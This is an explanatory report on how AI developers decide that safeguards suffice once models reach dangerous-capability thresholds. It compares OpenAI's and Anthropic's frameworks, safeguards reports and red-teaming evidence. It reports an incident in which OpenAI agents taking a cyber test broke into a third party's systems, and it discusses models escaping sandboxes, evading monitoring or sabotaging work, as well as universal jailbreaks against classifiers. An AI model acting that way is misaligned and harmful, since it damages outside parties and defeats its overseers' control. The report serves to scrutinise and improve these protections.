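# From dangerous-capability findings to safeguards: how AI developers decide that protections are sufficient for release

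## What lies between a capability finding and a decision to release?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has one of them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Most frameworks cover a few large dangers, including help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research beyond what people can oversee. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

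The main tool is the capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability. Once a model reaches it, the developer must have certain protections in place, called the required safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give meaningful help to a novice (anyone with basic relevant training) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when, connected to the right equipment, it can make a threat from start to finish with no person involved.

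When a company finds that a model has reached High capability, it must still determine whether the protections around the model are good enough for release. Most of the facts relevant to that question are not in the test results.

### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* attributes the underlying proposal to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI (2026) published this second policy document in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union.

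Anthropic's policy was a conditional promise, known as an if-then commitment. If a model reached a stated level of ability, the company would have a stated set of protections in place, which it called an AI Safety Level. If it could not put them in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. Nobody in 2023 could say when a model would be able to help a novice build a weapon, and heavy protections cost money and get in the way of legitimate users. A conditional promise let a developer delay those protections until its tests gave a reason to adopt them. People who disagreed about how soon the danger would come could still agree on what should happen when it did. Anthropic (2026) still describes its aim as risk governance that is "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

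In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, OpenAI announced its own framework and a team to run it. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks naming the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. They also promised that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted frameworks by early 2026, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had built on them.

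Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. It argued that the level of risk depends on every leading developer, so a company pausing alone would fall behind less careful rivals. It also said it had an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so would trigger costly protections or even a pause. This problem applies to any if-then rule. Williams and Freund point out that the promise had always had an exception, a narrow one for an extreme emergency in the first version and a wider one in the second, and they had never thought an actual pause likely. Anthropic has since added a line making clear that it remains free to pause. It now publishes regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk and give its reasons for going ahead. Because the promise to stop is now weaker, those reasons make up much of what outsiders can still examine.

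### The six steps

Six steps lead from a concern about a model to a decision to release it. OpenAI's own staff do most of this work, and a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company reviews it.

1. Harm scenario. Staff describe a route by which the model could lead to a severe harm: who would act, what stands in their way today, and what the model would give them. OpenAI calls this a threat model, and the Advisory Group approves it.
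2. Capability threshold. Staff work out which ability would make that route meaningfully more dangerous and write it into the framework. The Advisory Group reviews any change to the framework.
3. Test result. Researchers run automated tests, each with a score fixed beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed the threshold. They submit a Capabilities Report, and the Advisory Group decides whether the model has crossed it, has not, or needs closer study.
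4. Required safeguards. Staff list the ways the harm could come about in this particular release, choose safeguards against each, and settle how to measure every safeguard and what level it must reach.
5. Evidence that the safeguards work. Staff compile a Safeguards Report. It matches each route to harm with its safeguards, gives the evidence of their effectiveness and any notable limitations, and assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.
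6. Judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Advisory Group recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes other conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The final decision, called the sufficiency judgment, is whether the safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI gave this judgment in one sentence of *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical (for cybersecurity), the company announced that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It did not publish the full safeguards report. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public account of the model's tests and protections, summarizes the report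 without the details that might help attackers. Some developers and researchers want such reports to be written as safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Leadership appoints the Advisory Group's members to one-year terms and may decide without the group's participation. The people who assess the safeguards are therefore appointed by the people who want to release the model. The group may also consider marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what other companies' models already make possible.

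### What the safeguards are for

Misuse risk is the danger that someone will get the model to help them cause harm. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a user may get round this training with a jailbreak, an input that makes the model comply. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, so an attacker needs only one. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate models that check inputs, outputs or the main model's internal activity and can block harmful content. They also ban accounts, and give trusted access, with looser restrictions, to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Defence in depth means using several such layers so that each can catch what another misses.

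Misaligned action is harm that a model causes by taking steps nobody authorised. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. Account bans don't help here because there is no malicious user. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names three safeguards: training that makes unauthorised actions less likely, monitoring that detects them, and security measures that limit what the model can reach. A model can cause this kind of harm before anyone outside the company uses it, which is one reason OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level.

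Theft concerns the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Someone who steals them can run the model on other computers, without the developer's classifiers, monitors and account bans, and can retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. Any argument that the safeguards against misuse are sufficient therefore assumes that the weights will not be stolen. For this reason, Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which the company first activated in May 2025, consists of a Deployment Standard against misuse and a Security Standard against theft.

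### Ability and protection need different evidence

To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, testers try to measure the most it can do. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

To judge sufficiency, the company has to put the protections back and assess what attackers, ordinary users and the model could still do. The answer depends on how long attackers persist, how many accounts they can open, and how quickly staff close off a new jailbreak. OpenAI used to rerun the capability tests on the safeguarded model. Its 2025 framework abandoned that as a "flawed approach" and instead assesses how effective each safeguard is. A model's refusal of a plainly worded test question doesn't show that it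 would still refuse if an attacker rephrased the question and tried again.

Refusals can also distort a test of ability. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning mark of 80%. When the company counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. The 90% is an upper bound, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong, but the raw score reflected the model's refusal training as well as its ability.

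Safeguard tests are also limited because their results depend heavily on the attacks used. When OpenAI tested Astra without its surrounding classifiers on a fixed set of attack prompts about severe biological harm, the model refused 98.2% of them. The preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 10.3%, but OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat earlier models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, tested a safeguarded version of Astra with its own requests, and the model refused 82.9% of those SecureBio thought it should refuse. None of these percentages is the probability that a determined attacker would fail.

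### An invented finding, followed to release

Suppose a developer worries that someone with a biology degree but no laboratory experience could use its new model to grow and release a known pathogen. Its experts think such people are stopped today by a lack of practical skill, the kind a supervisor would correct in the lab. OpenAI works from a similar hypothesis. If the real obstacle is instead obtaining the pathogen, the developer will measure the wrong ability and may protect against the wrong requests.

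The developer sets its threshold at "meaningful" help to a novice, though careful people could disagree about whether doubling a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is meaningful. Testers then give the model 200 questions about failed experiments, and it gets 60% right, compared with 35% for experienced virologists. This doesn't show whether a novice with the model would succeed in a real laboratory, and finding out would mean putting novices in one for months. The developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, so it proceeds as if it has. OpenAI did this with Astra, which exceeded the warning mark on three of four biology tests, though two of those tests may now be too easy to be informative.

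Doubt at this point benefits the public because it leads to more protection. Once the safeguards are in place, doubt can have the opposite effect. If testers have failed to break them, a developer may treat the absence of a known failure as a reason to release, and someone has to insist on waiting because the safeguards could still have undiscovered flaws.

Our developer trains the model to refuse, adds a classifier, bans accounts that keep trying and secures the weights. But it overlooks one group of business customers who reach the model through an older interface, where the classifier does not run. Testing the classifier more thoroughly would not reveal this gap.

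Where the classifier runs, it blocks 99% of the harmful requests in the developer's test set. The attacker in the scenario needs answers to about 300 questions over several months. If each request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the attacker would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one answer, but would get only three on average, which is far too few. This argument depends on the harm scenario's assumption that the attacker needs sustained help. OpenAI makes the same assumption, and so worries less about a single response that gets past one layer.

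But the requests are not independent. An attacker who finds a phrasing that the classifier misses will use it 300 times, and if the same phrasing also gets past the model's refusals, both layers fail at once. To look for such common-cause failures, the developer hires red-teamers, people who try to defeat the safeguards. After 1,000 hours they have found one universal jailbreak, which staff fix. This gives some evidence about how well the safeguards would withstand attackers of similar skill and patience, but rather little about how they would withstand a group willing to spend 10,000 hours.

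It remains to put a size on the residual risk. In its simplest form it is a product:

expected successful attacks per year = people who seriously try × share who get past the safeguards × chance that they then succeed

If ten people a year try to use the model for an attack, a tenth of them get past the safeguards, and each of those has a 1-in-100 chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 a year, or one a century. If the red-teamers overrated the safeguards and half get through, it is one every twenty years. Red-teaming helps estimate the share who get through, and laboratory trials help estimate their chance of success after that. No test of the model helps estimate how many people will try, and a tenfold error in that number changes the result as much as a tenfold error in either of the others.

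Even when every factor is right, someone must still decide whether a 1% chance each year of an event that could kill thousands is acceptable. A developer that has stated how much risk it will accept has an acceptance criterion. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the remaining risk but gives no number, so the Advisory Group and the leadership decide case by case. Their decision can also become outdated, because a new jailbreak published a month after release would immediately change the middle factor. OpenAI has committed to recording, with each justification, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold.

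## Which safeguards do the frameworks require at each threshold?

Companies usually commit in advance, in their frameworks, to certain kinds of protection at each threshold, unlike the developer in the invented example, which chose its safeguards as it went along. OpenAI still uses version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, but announced in August 2026 that it would revise it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, which was still the latest published version in mid-November.

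The table lists what each company requires. "Internal use" means use by the company's own staff and automated systems, which can begin well before release.

| Developer and threshold | Required safeguards | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Security against theft; protections against misuse | Security during development; misuse protections only before release |
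| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | Security against theft; protections against misuse; protections against misaligned action | Security during development; misuse protections before release; misalignment protections for large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI: High, AI self-improvement | Security against theft | During development |
| OpenAI: Critical, all three areas | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, then meet it | During development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
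| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections, or better | Continuously; no separate rule for internal use |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider set of uses; advice to policymakers | Continuously; no separate rule for internal use |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A published account of the models' abilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | Every three to six months; within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier |
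| Anthropic: automated research and development | Security research, logging of critical development work, alignment assessments, stronger red-teaming, externally reviewed reports | Partly under way already; same reporting deadlines |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity | None in this policy | Not applicable |

### OpenAI promises a result

OpenAI expects that a model at the High threshold in biology and chemistry would make terrorist attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent, so it requires protections against misuse before the model reaches customers. It requires security controls earlier, because someone could steal the weights at any point in development. The biology row does not address the risk of the model acting on its own.

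Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High in cybersecurity when it removes a bottleneck that now limits cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. Such a model might also attack OpenAI's own systems. It could escape the sandbox (the closed environment in which developers run it) or evade monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose control of all the other risks as well. The cybersecurity row therefore includes protections against misaligned action, which OpenAI requires "for large-scale internal deployment", though it does not define large-scale.

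The third area is AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI requires only security controls at this level and treats it mainly as a warning that it must start on the larger investments needed at Critical.

The table in the framework refers throughout to safeguards "meeting High standard", and the appendices explain the phrase. For security, OpenAI lists practices it will require, including limits on which staff can reach the weights, several layers of barriers, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. For misuse it has no such list. Instead, OpenAI must deal with every plausible known route to severe harm by establishing at least one of three claims:

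- Users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, because it refuses and withstands jailbreaks.
- Monitors will catch a harmful user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- The people who have access will not use it for that harm.

One claim can be enough for a given route. OpenAI could in principle let a small group of vetted scientists use a model that refuses very little, based on the claim about who they are, while relying on refusals and monitoring for the general public. The appendix also suggests ways to measure each claim, such as what resources a red-teamer needs for each success, how long staff take to close off a newly discovered jailbreak, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. However, OpenAI sets the levels for each release and warns that its examples are not a checklist. To tell whether a release complied, an outsider therefore also needs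 the Safeguards Report, with the levels OpenAI chose and the results it got.

At the Critical threshold, the framework lists no safeguards for any of the three areas and instead requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified some. When Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI decided that the safeguards had to robustly stop malicious users and quickly detect and contain misaligned actions, both during development and after release.

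OpenAI's practice has also moved beyond its April 2025 table. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, sets out protections by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protections against both misuse and misalignment for release. At High, the table requires misalignment protections only for cybersecurity.

### Anthropic promises particular measures

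Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 and has since divided its requirements into two columns. The first lists what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it will advocate but "cannot commit to following" alone.

The firmest of Anthropic's own commitments concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. It applies to models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for this danger. These include blocking classifiers at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They also include access controls for trusted users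 exempt from the classifiers, red-teaming, payments for jailbreak reports, and security controls. Anthropic may change the details but may not weaken the protections.

Anthropic commits to a named minimum set of safeguards, whereas OpenAI promises that its safeguards will sufficiently minimise the risk and leaves itself free to choose them. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry standard for this threshold, under which individuals and small teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't guarantee this because attackers keep adapting. An outsider could in principle check whether Anthropic is meeting its minimum by testing today's classifiers against the original ones. But if ASL-3 turned out to be inadequate for a more capable model, the same minimum would still apply, and nothing in the entry would oblige Anthropic to go further.

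In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats that the Security Standard must withstand. It reasoned that the weapons threat depends on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak makes possible more easily than a theft does. It also reasoned that few employees could steal the weights. This argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the model private, but weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because anyone can then use an unguarded model.

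Not every Claude model gets the full set of safeguards. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists separate mitigations for the less capable ASL-2 models and for ASL-3 models, which have real-time classifiers, later review of conversations, access controls and a bounty programme.

Safeguards can also lapse after a developer commits to them. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractor chats for eleven months. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considered this the most serious disclosure in the August 2026 Risk Report, ahead of the change in the misalignment rating that led most of the press coverage. According to the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. A general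 clause on Risk Reports in Anthropic's policy commits the company either to keep its practices in line with the mitigations it has described or to track and report noteworthy deviations. Anthropic could therefore argue that a lapse it discloses is not a breach.

For the remaining thresholds, Anthropic promises less protection and more disclosure. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it commits on its own to extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Its industry column, which sets out what it thinks safety would take, has a much higher bar, at which even a well-funded team would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or get at its weights. It puts the security needed at roughly level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, a research institute. For misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, it commits only to describing its systems, their monitoring and the overall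 risk. At the automated-research threshold, it also commits to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, and an internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes. AI systems will search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

Cybersecurity is missing from both columns. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 edition, quotes Anthropic as writing that cyber operations "require significant investigation", which fell short of setting a threshold that required safeguards. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had no entry for cyber, and none of the four updates since has added one. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and a cyberattack might not qualify.

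In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds it "odd, even now" to leave cyberattacks out of the core threats, while understanding the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. The August report gives some support to this objection, because it has no chapter or rating for cyber abilities even though, by the count of rud.is, they drove more of its changes than anything else. Anthropic assesses cyberattacks in a separate document that it wrote for legal purposes, but that document doesn't specify what protections the *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires for a Claude model as capable at hacking as Astra.

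### When does a requirement take effect?

A company can add the required safeguards once it has confirmed that a model crossed the threshold, or as soon as it can no longer rule this out. Confirmation may take months, and under the first rule the company can release the model in the meantime without the extra safeguards, so the public bears the risk that the model has already crossed the threshold.

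OpenAI's framework leaves the choice to the Safety Advisory Group, which weighs all the evidence, so a test score above the warning mark triggers nothing automatically. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI describes this as "an abundance of caution", so the practice is voluntary.

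OpenAI requires staff to begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capability and immediately required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, in addition to the monitoring it already required in training and testing. More than three weeks later, it announced its conclusion that Astra had met the threshold. Changes to an existing model's availability can also trigger the process. If OpenAI allows customers to retrain the model, or publishes its weights, the old reports may no longer apply and the process has to start again.

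Anthropic used to have the stricter rule, which from October 2024 required it to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biological-weapons threshold, but it could no longer show that the model hadn't, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards.

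This rule works well when the extra safeguards are not too burdensome and the doubt is confined to one area. It becomes harder to apply as models improve and tests no longer distinguish between them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, which is the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. But it said ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it liked. Rather than rely on those assessments, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

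Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a far more demanding one. Under the current wording, Anthropic will count the threshold as met "if we determine" either that its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons likely to involve automated research. Anthropic previously had to show that a model had not crossed the threshold, but now it has to find that the model has. However, it still publishes its assessment of sabotage risk for much less capable systems, because the policy's entry on misaligned AI covers systems for which sabotage is merely plausible.

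"Dramatic acceleration" means twice the rate of progress. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress stayed constant only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that when AI is only offsetting a slowdown, the trend would probably continue rather than speed up. AI could therefore be doing most of the work of sustaining progress without triggering the policy's heaviest measures.

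OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires an even greater speedup, a fivefold acceleration over 2024 sustained for several months, though a superhuman AI research scientist would also qualify. But crossing it would oblige OpenAI to halt development until it had specified a safeguards standard, while Anthropic would respond mostly with research, monitoring and reporting. Anthropic has also promised to delay development in some circumstances, depending on what its rivals do.

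### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics objected that the company's table required misalignment safeguards at that level. OpenAI replied that a condition in the same row meant the safeguards were not required.

In the column that describes risks, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get past its sandboxes or monitoring could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause a severe harm such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. The safeguards column requires misalignment protections but does not include this condition.

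OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose. The company calls the safeguards in the table "risk-specific", so each should address a risk in the column beside it. The cybersecurity row contains two risks. People could use the model to attack more targets, which protections against misuse address. The model could also evade OpenAI's controls, a risk the company describes only in combination with autonomy. If a model cannot sustain a long operation by itself, the risk that calls for misalignment protections is absent. In a separate table, on abilities it is still researching, OpenAI says it might respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a misalignment safeguards report for any model that is High or Critical in any area. This also suggests that autonomy is what makes the report necessary.

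But that separate table also creates a difficulty for OpenAI. If autonomy together with High capability in *any* area already calls for a misalignment report, the special requirement in the cybersecurity row adds little unless it applies without autonomy. OpenAI limited that requirement to large-scale internal deployment, and could have added autonomy as a condition in the same line.

The appendix on misalignment is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims the company can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which the appendix proposes to support with tests showing that the model cannot act with long-range autonomy. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to satisfy the requirement, and listing it there would be strange if a model without autonomy were never subject to the requirement.

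The critics' reading therefore fits the text better, though its consequences are smaller than they sound. Before using GPT-5.3-Codex widely inside the company, OpenAI would have had to document its evidence that the model lacked autonomy in a Safeguards Report and have the Safety Advisory Group judge that evidence. It would not necessarily have had to add any new monitors. On OpenAI's reading, staff can decide that the model lacks autonomy without writing such a report.

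That difference matters because evidence about autonomy is hard to get. Long-range autonomy is on OpenAI's research list, which is for abilities that OpenAI cannot yet measure rigorously or that pose no direct risk. OpenAI regards its capability tests as lower bounds, so a low autonomy score is a weak basis for an exemption. If OpenAI were as cautious about autonomy as it has been about other thresholds, it would have to apply the misalignment safeguards unless it could rule out long-range autonomy.

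The Hugging Face incident that summer exposed a gap in both readings. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems were taking a test, which is hardly a large-scale internal deployment, so even the critics' version of the rule might not have required safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, and had not monitored all training and other runs in which models used tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools.

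### What California and New York add

The dispute came a few weeks after these documents acquired legal weight under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, which is more than the mandate to publish described in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It also prohibits the developer from making materially false statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

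The act does not prescribe the safeguards. Anthropic, which endorsed it, praised the flexibility it leaves to developers and argued that they could no longer abandon their commitments "quietly". A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version with its reasons. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes, and its justification for them, within 30 days.

The safeguards that the law requires also depend on which document counts as the framework. In December 2025, Anthropic designated a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The law therefore applies to Anthropic's handling of cyber risk, which the voluntary policy leaves out. The promise to maintain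 ASL-3 is in the voluntary policy, so SB 53 requires Anthropic to keep it only as far as the compliance framework repeats it.

OpenAI made the same division in May 2026, three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex release. It calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach but designates the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* as its California document. Their thresholds overlap, and the governance document's middle and top tiers for cyberattacks repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. However, the governance document sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

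The governance document, however, has no equivalent of the table that attaches safeguards to each threshold. In it, OpenAI commits to tailoring its protections to the model and to not deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The document does not repeat the requirement for misalignment protections in large-scale internal use, or the rule that OpenAI must halt development at Critical. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model will get around its overseers. If the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose today, OpenAI could argue that the disputed clause is outside the framework it is legally required to follow. Critics could answer that, according to the governance document, the two texts together describe OpenAI's practices.

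New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Developers must follow the framework they publish, but they decide most of its content. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, the law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

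## How does a safeguards report argue that the safeguards suffice?

Neither the frameworks nor the new state laws define exactly what counts as adequate protection, so a developer has to work that out for each release and give its reasons. OpenAI's staff do this in the Safeguards Report, which the company introduced in April 2025, noting that Anthropic's policy already had something similar. OpenAI asks that the report cover the routes to harm and their safeguards, evidence that the safeguards work, the residual risk, and any notable limitations.

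The rest of the argument depends on the list of routes to harm being complete. If the invented developer's staff had forgotten their older interface, their report could have been accurate in every line and still missed the gap.

Where the danger is a malicious user, OpenAI's staff must establish at least one of the three claims listed earlier (robustness, usage monitoring or trust-based access) for each route. Different findings would undermine each claim. One universal jailbreak can be enough to disprove robustness. A monitoring claim can hold despite many jailbreaks if staff stop the user before the harm grows too large, but it fails if they take three weeks to read an alert. Trust-based access doesn't depend on refusals, and it fails when someone steals a vetted scientist's login. A developer that relies on monitoring therefore has to measure how quickly it detects and stops people, and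 a high refusal score adds little support to its case.

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways write a stricter kind of document, the safety case, which sets out a claim, the evidence, the argument connecting the two, and the limits within which the argument holds. OpenAI's four items cover most of this, but none of them requires staff to write out the argument. For example, a report could state that red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours without stating the inference that a novice will not find one either. Readers can challenge that inference only if it is written down.

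Anthropic published the first full example in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures, and its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document, argues that they are enough. The table compares the report's contents with OpenAI's requirements.

| Part of a safety case | What OpenAI requires | What Anthropic wrote in May 2025 |
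|---|---|---|
| Claim | The safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | The safeguards put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to a weapon |
| Argument | Routes to harm, each matched with safeguards | Seven ways to get sustained help from the model, with reasons why the safeguards reduce the risk from each |
| Evidence | Details of how well the safeguards work | Red-teaming, automated tests, a test of repairs, a trial with 24 novices |
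| Limits | Remaining risk and notable limitations | Two stated assumptions, known weaknesses of the tests, changes that would call for a new assessment |

### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

In 2025 Anthropic's threshold for help to novices covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To make this threshold testable, Anthropic consulted the consultancy Deloitte, SecureBio and a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic concluded that a non-expert would need weeks or months for a weapons project and would have to ask the model dozens of questions.

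An attacker with dozens of questions has to get past the safeguards dozens of times, and so would want a "highly effective universal jailbreak". Anthropic calls a jailbreak "highly effective" if the answers it produces are nearly as detailed and correct as those of an unguarded model. In 2025 anyone could find universal jailbreaks for most AI models with an internet search. Anthropic therefore treated a publicly known universal jailbreak as the main danger and built the rest of its argument around making such jailbreaks rare.

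This choice left several things out of scope. Anthropic did not aim to block single facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, though its classifiers often do. The classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, although the threshold covers four types of weapon. Anthropic also counted only the harm that AI adds to what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023.

The most debatable exclusion is short conversations, where a novice might get a complete plan from the model in one session and then carry it out alone. Anthropic admitted it had no confident view of how likely this was, but thought that a person with months to spend would gain far more from ongoing advice. That guess was reasonable in 2025 but becomes less reliable as models improve, because a model that can work for hours on one request may provide in a single answer what used to take dozens of exchanges.

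Outsiders cannot check much of the threat mapping. Anthropic's policy asked for a "compelling case" that staff had mapped the threats sufficiently, but the company has good reason to keep the details internal, since publishing them could give attackers ideas. The public can therefore examine the evidence about jailbreaks in some detail but must largely trust the company on how much jailbreaks matter.

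### How the protections fit together

The main protection is the Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations in real time. To build them, Anthropic's staff wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses of the model into prohibited ones, clearly harmless ones, and ones that might be legitimate but are close to dangerous ones. They generated artificial examples of all three and trained language models to tell them apart. The borderline examples matter because a classifier trained without them could learn to block virology in general.

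Slower, more powerful classifiers review conversations after the model has answered and can detect that somebody is using a jailbreak. Outside firms search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials, and a bounty programme pays people who report new jailbreaks. Staff use these findings to retrain the real-time classifiers. Some vetted customers use the model without the real-time classifiers, subject to monitoring.

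The argument can therefore hold even if the classifiers can be broken. Anthropic claims that universal jailbreaks will be hard to find, that it will probably hear about the ones people do find, and that it can quickly fix the weaknesses they exploit. Its evidence for the first claim is much stronger than its evidence for the other two.

### Three thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

Before the release, Anthropic had tested earlier versions of the classifiers against human attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues, reports that 405 invited red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a guarded model. None found a universal jailbreak that got answers from the model about as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the target questions.

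The testers' failure to find one doesn't show that attackers will fail too. Even if every hour had the same chance of success, 3,000 hours without success would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an average of one discovery per 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who spent 10,000 hours between them could find ten. The chance of success also varies from hour to hour. Spread evenly over the 405 people invited, 3,000 hours is about seven and a half each, which is little evidence of what a skilled person could do in two weeks.

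Anthropic got some evidence on that point from a public challenge that asked people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. An automatic grader told them how well they were doing. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after answering seven questions, they needed at least three more hours for the last one.

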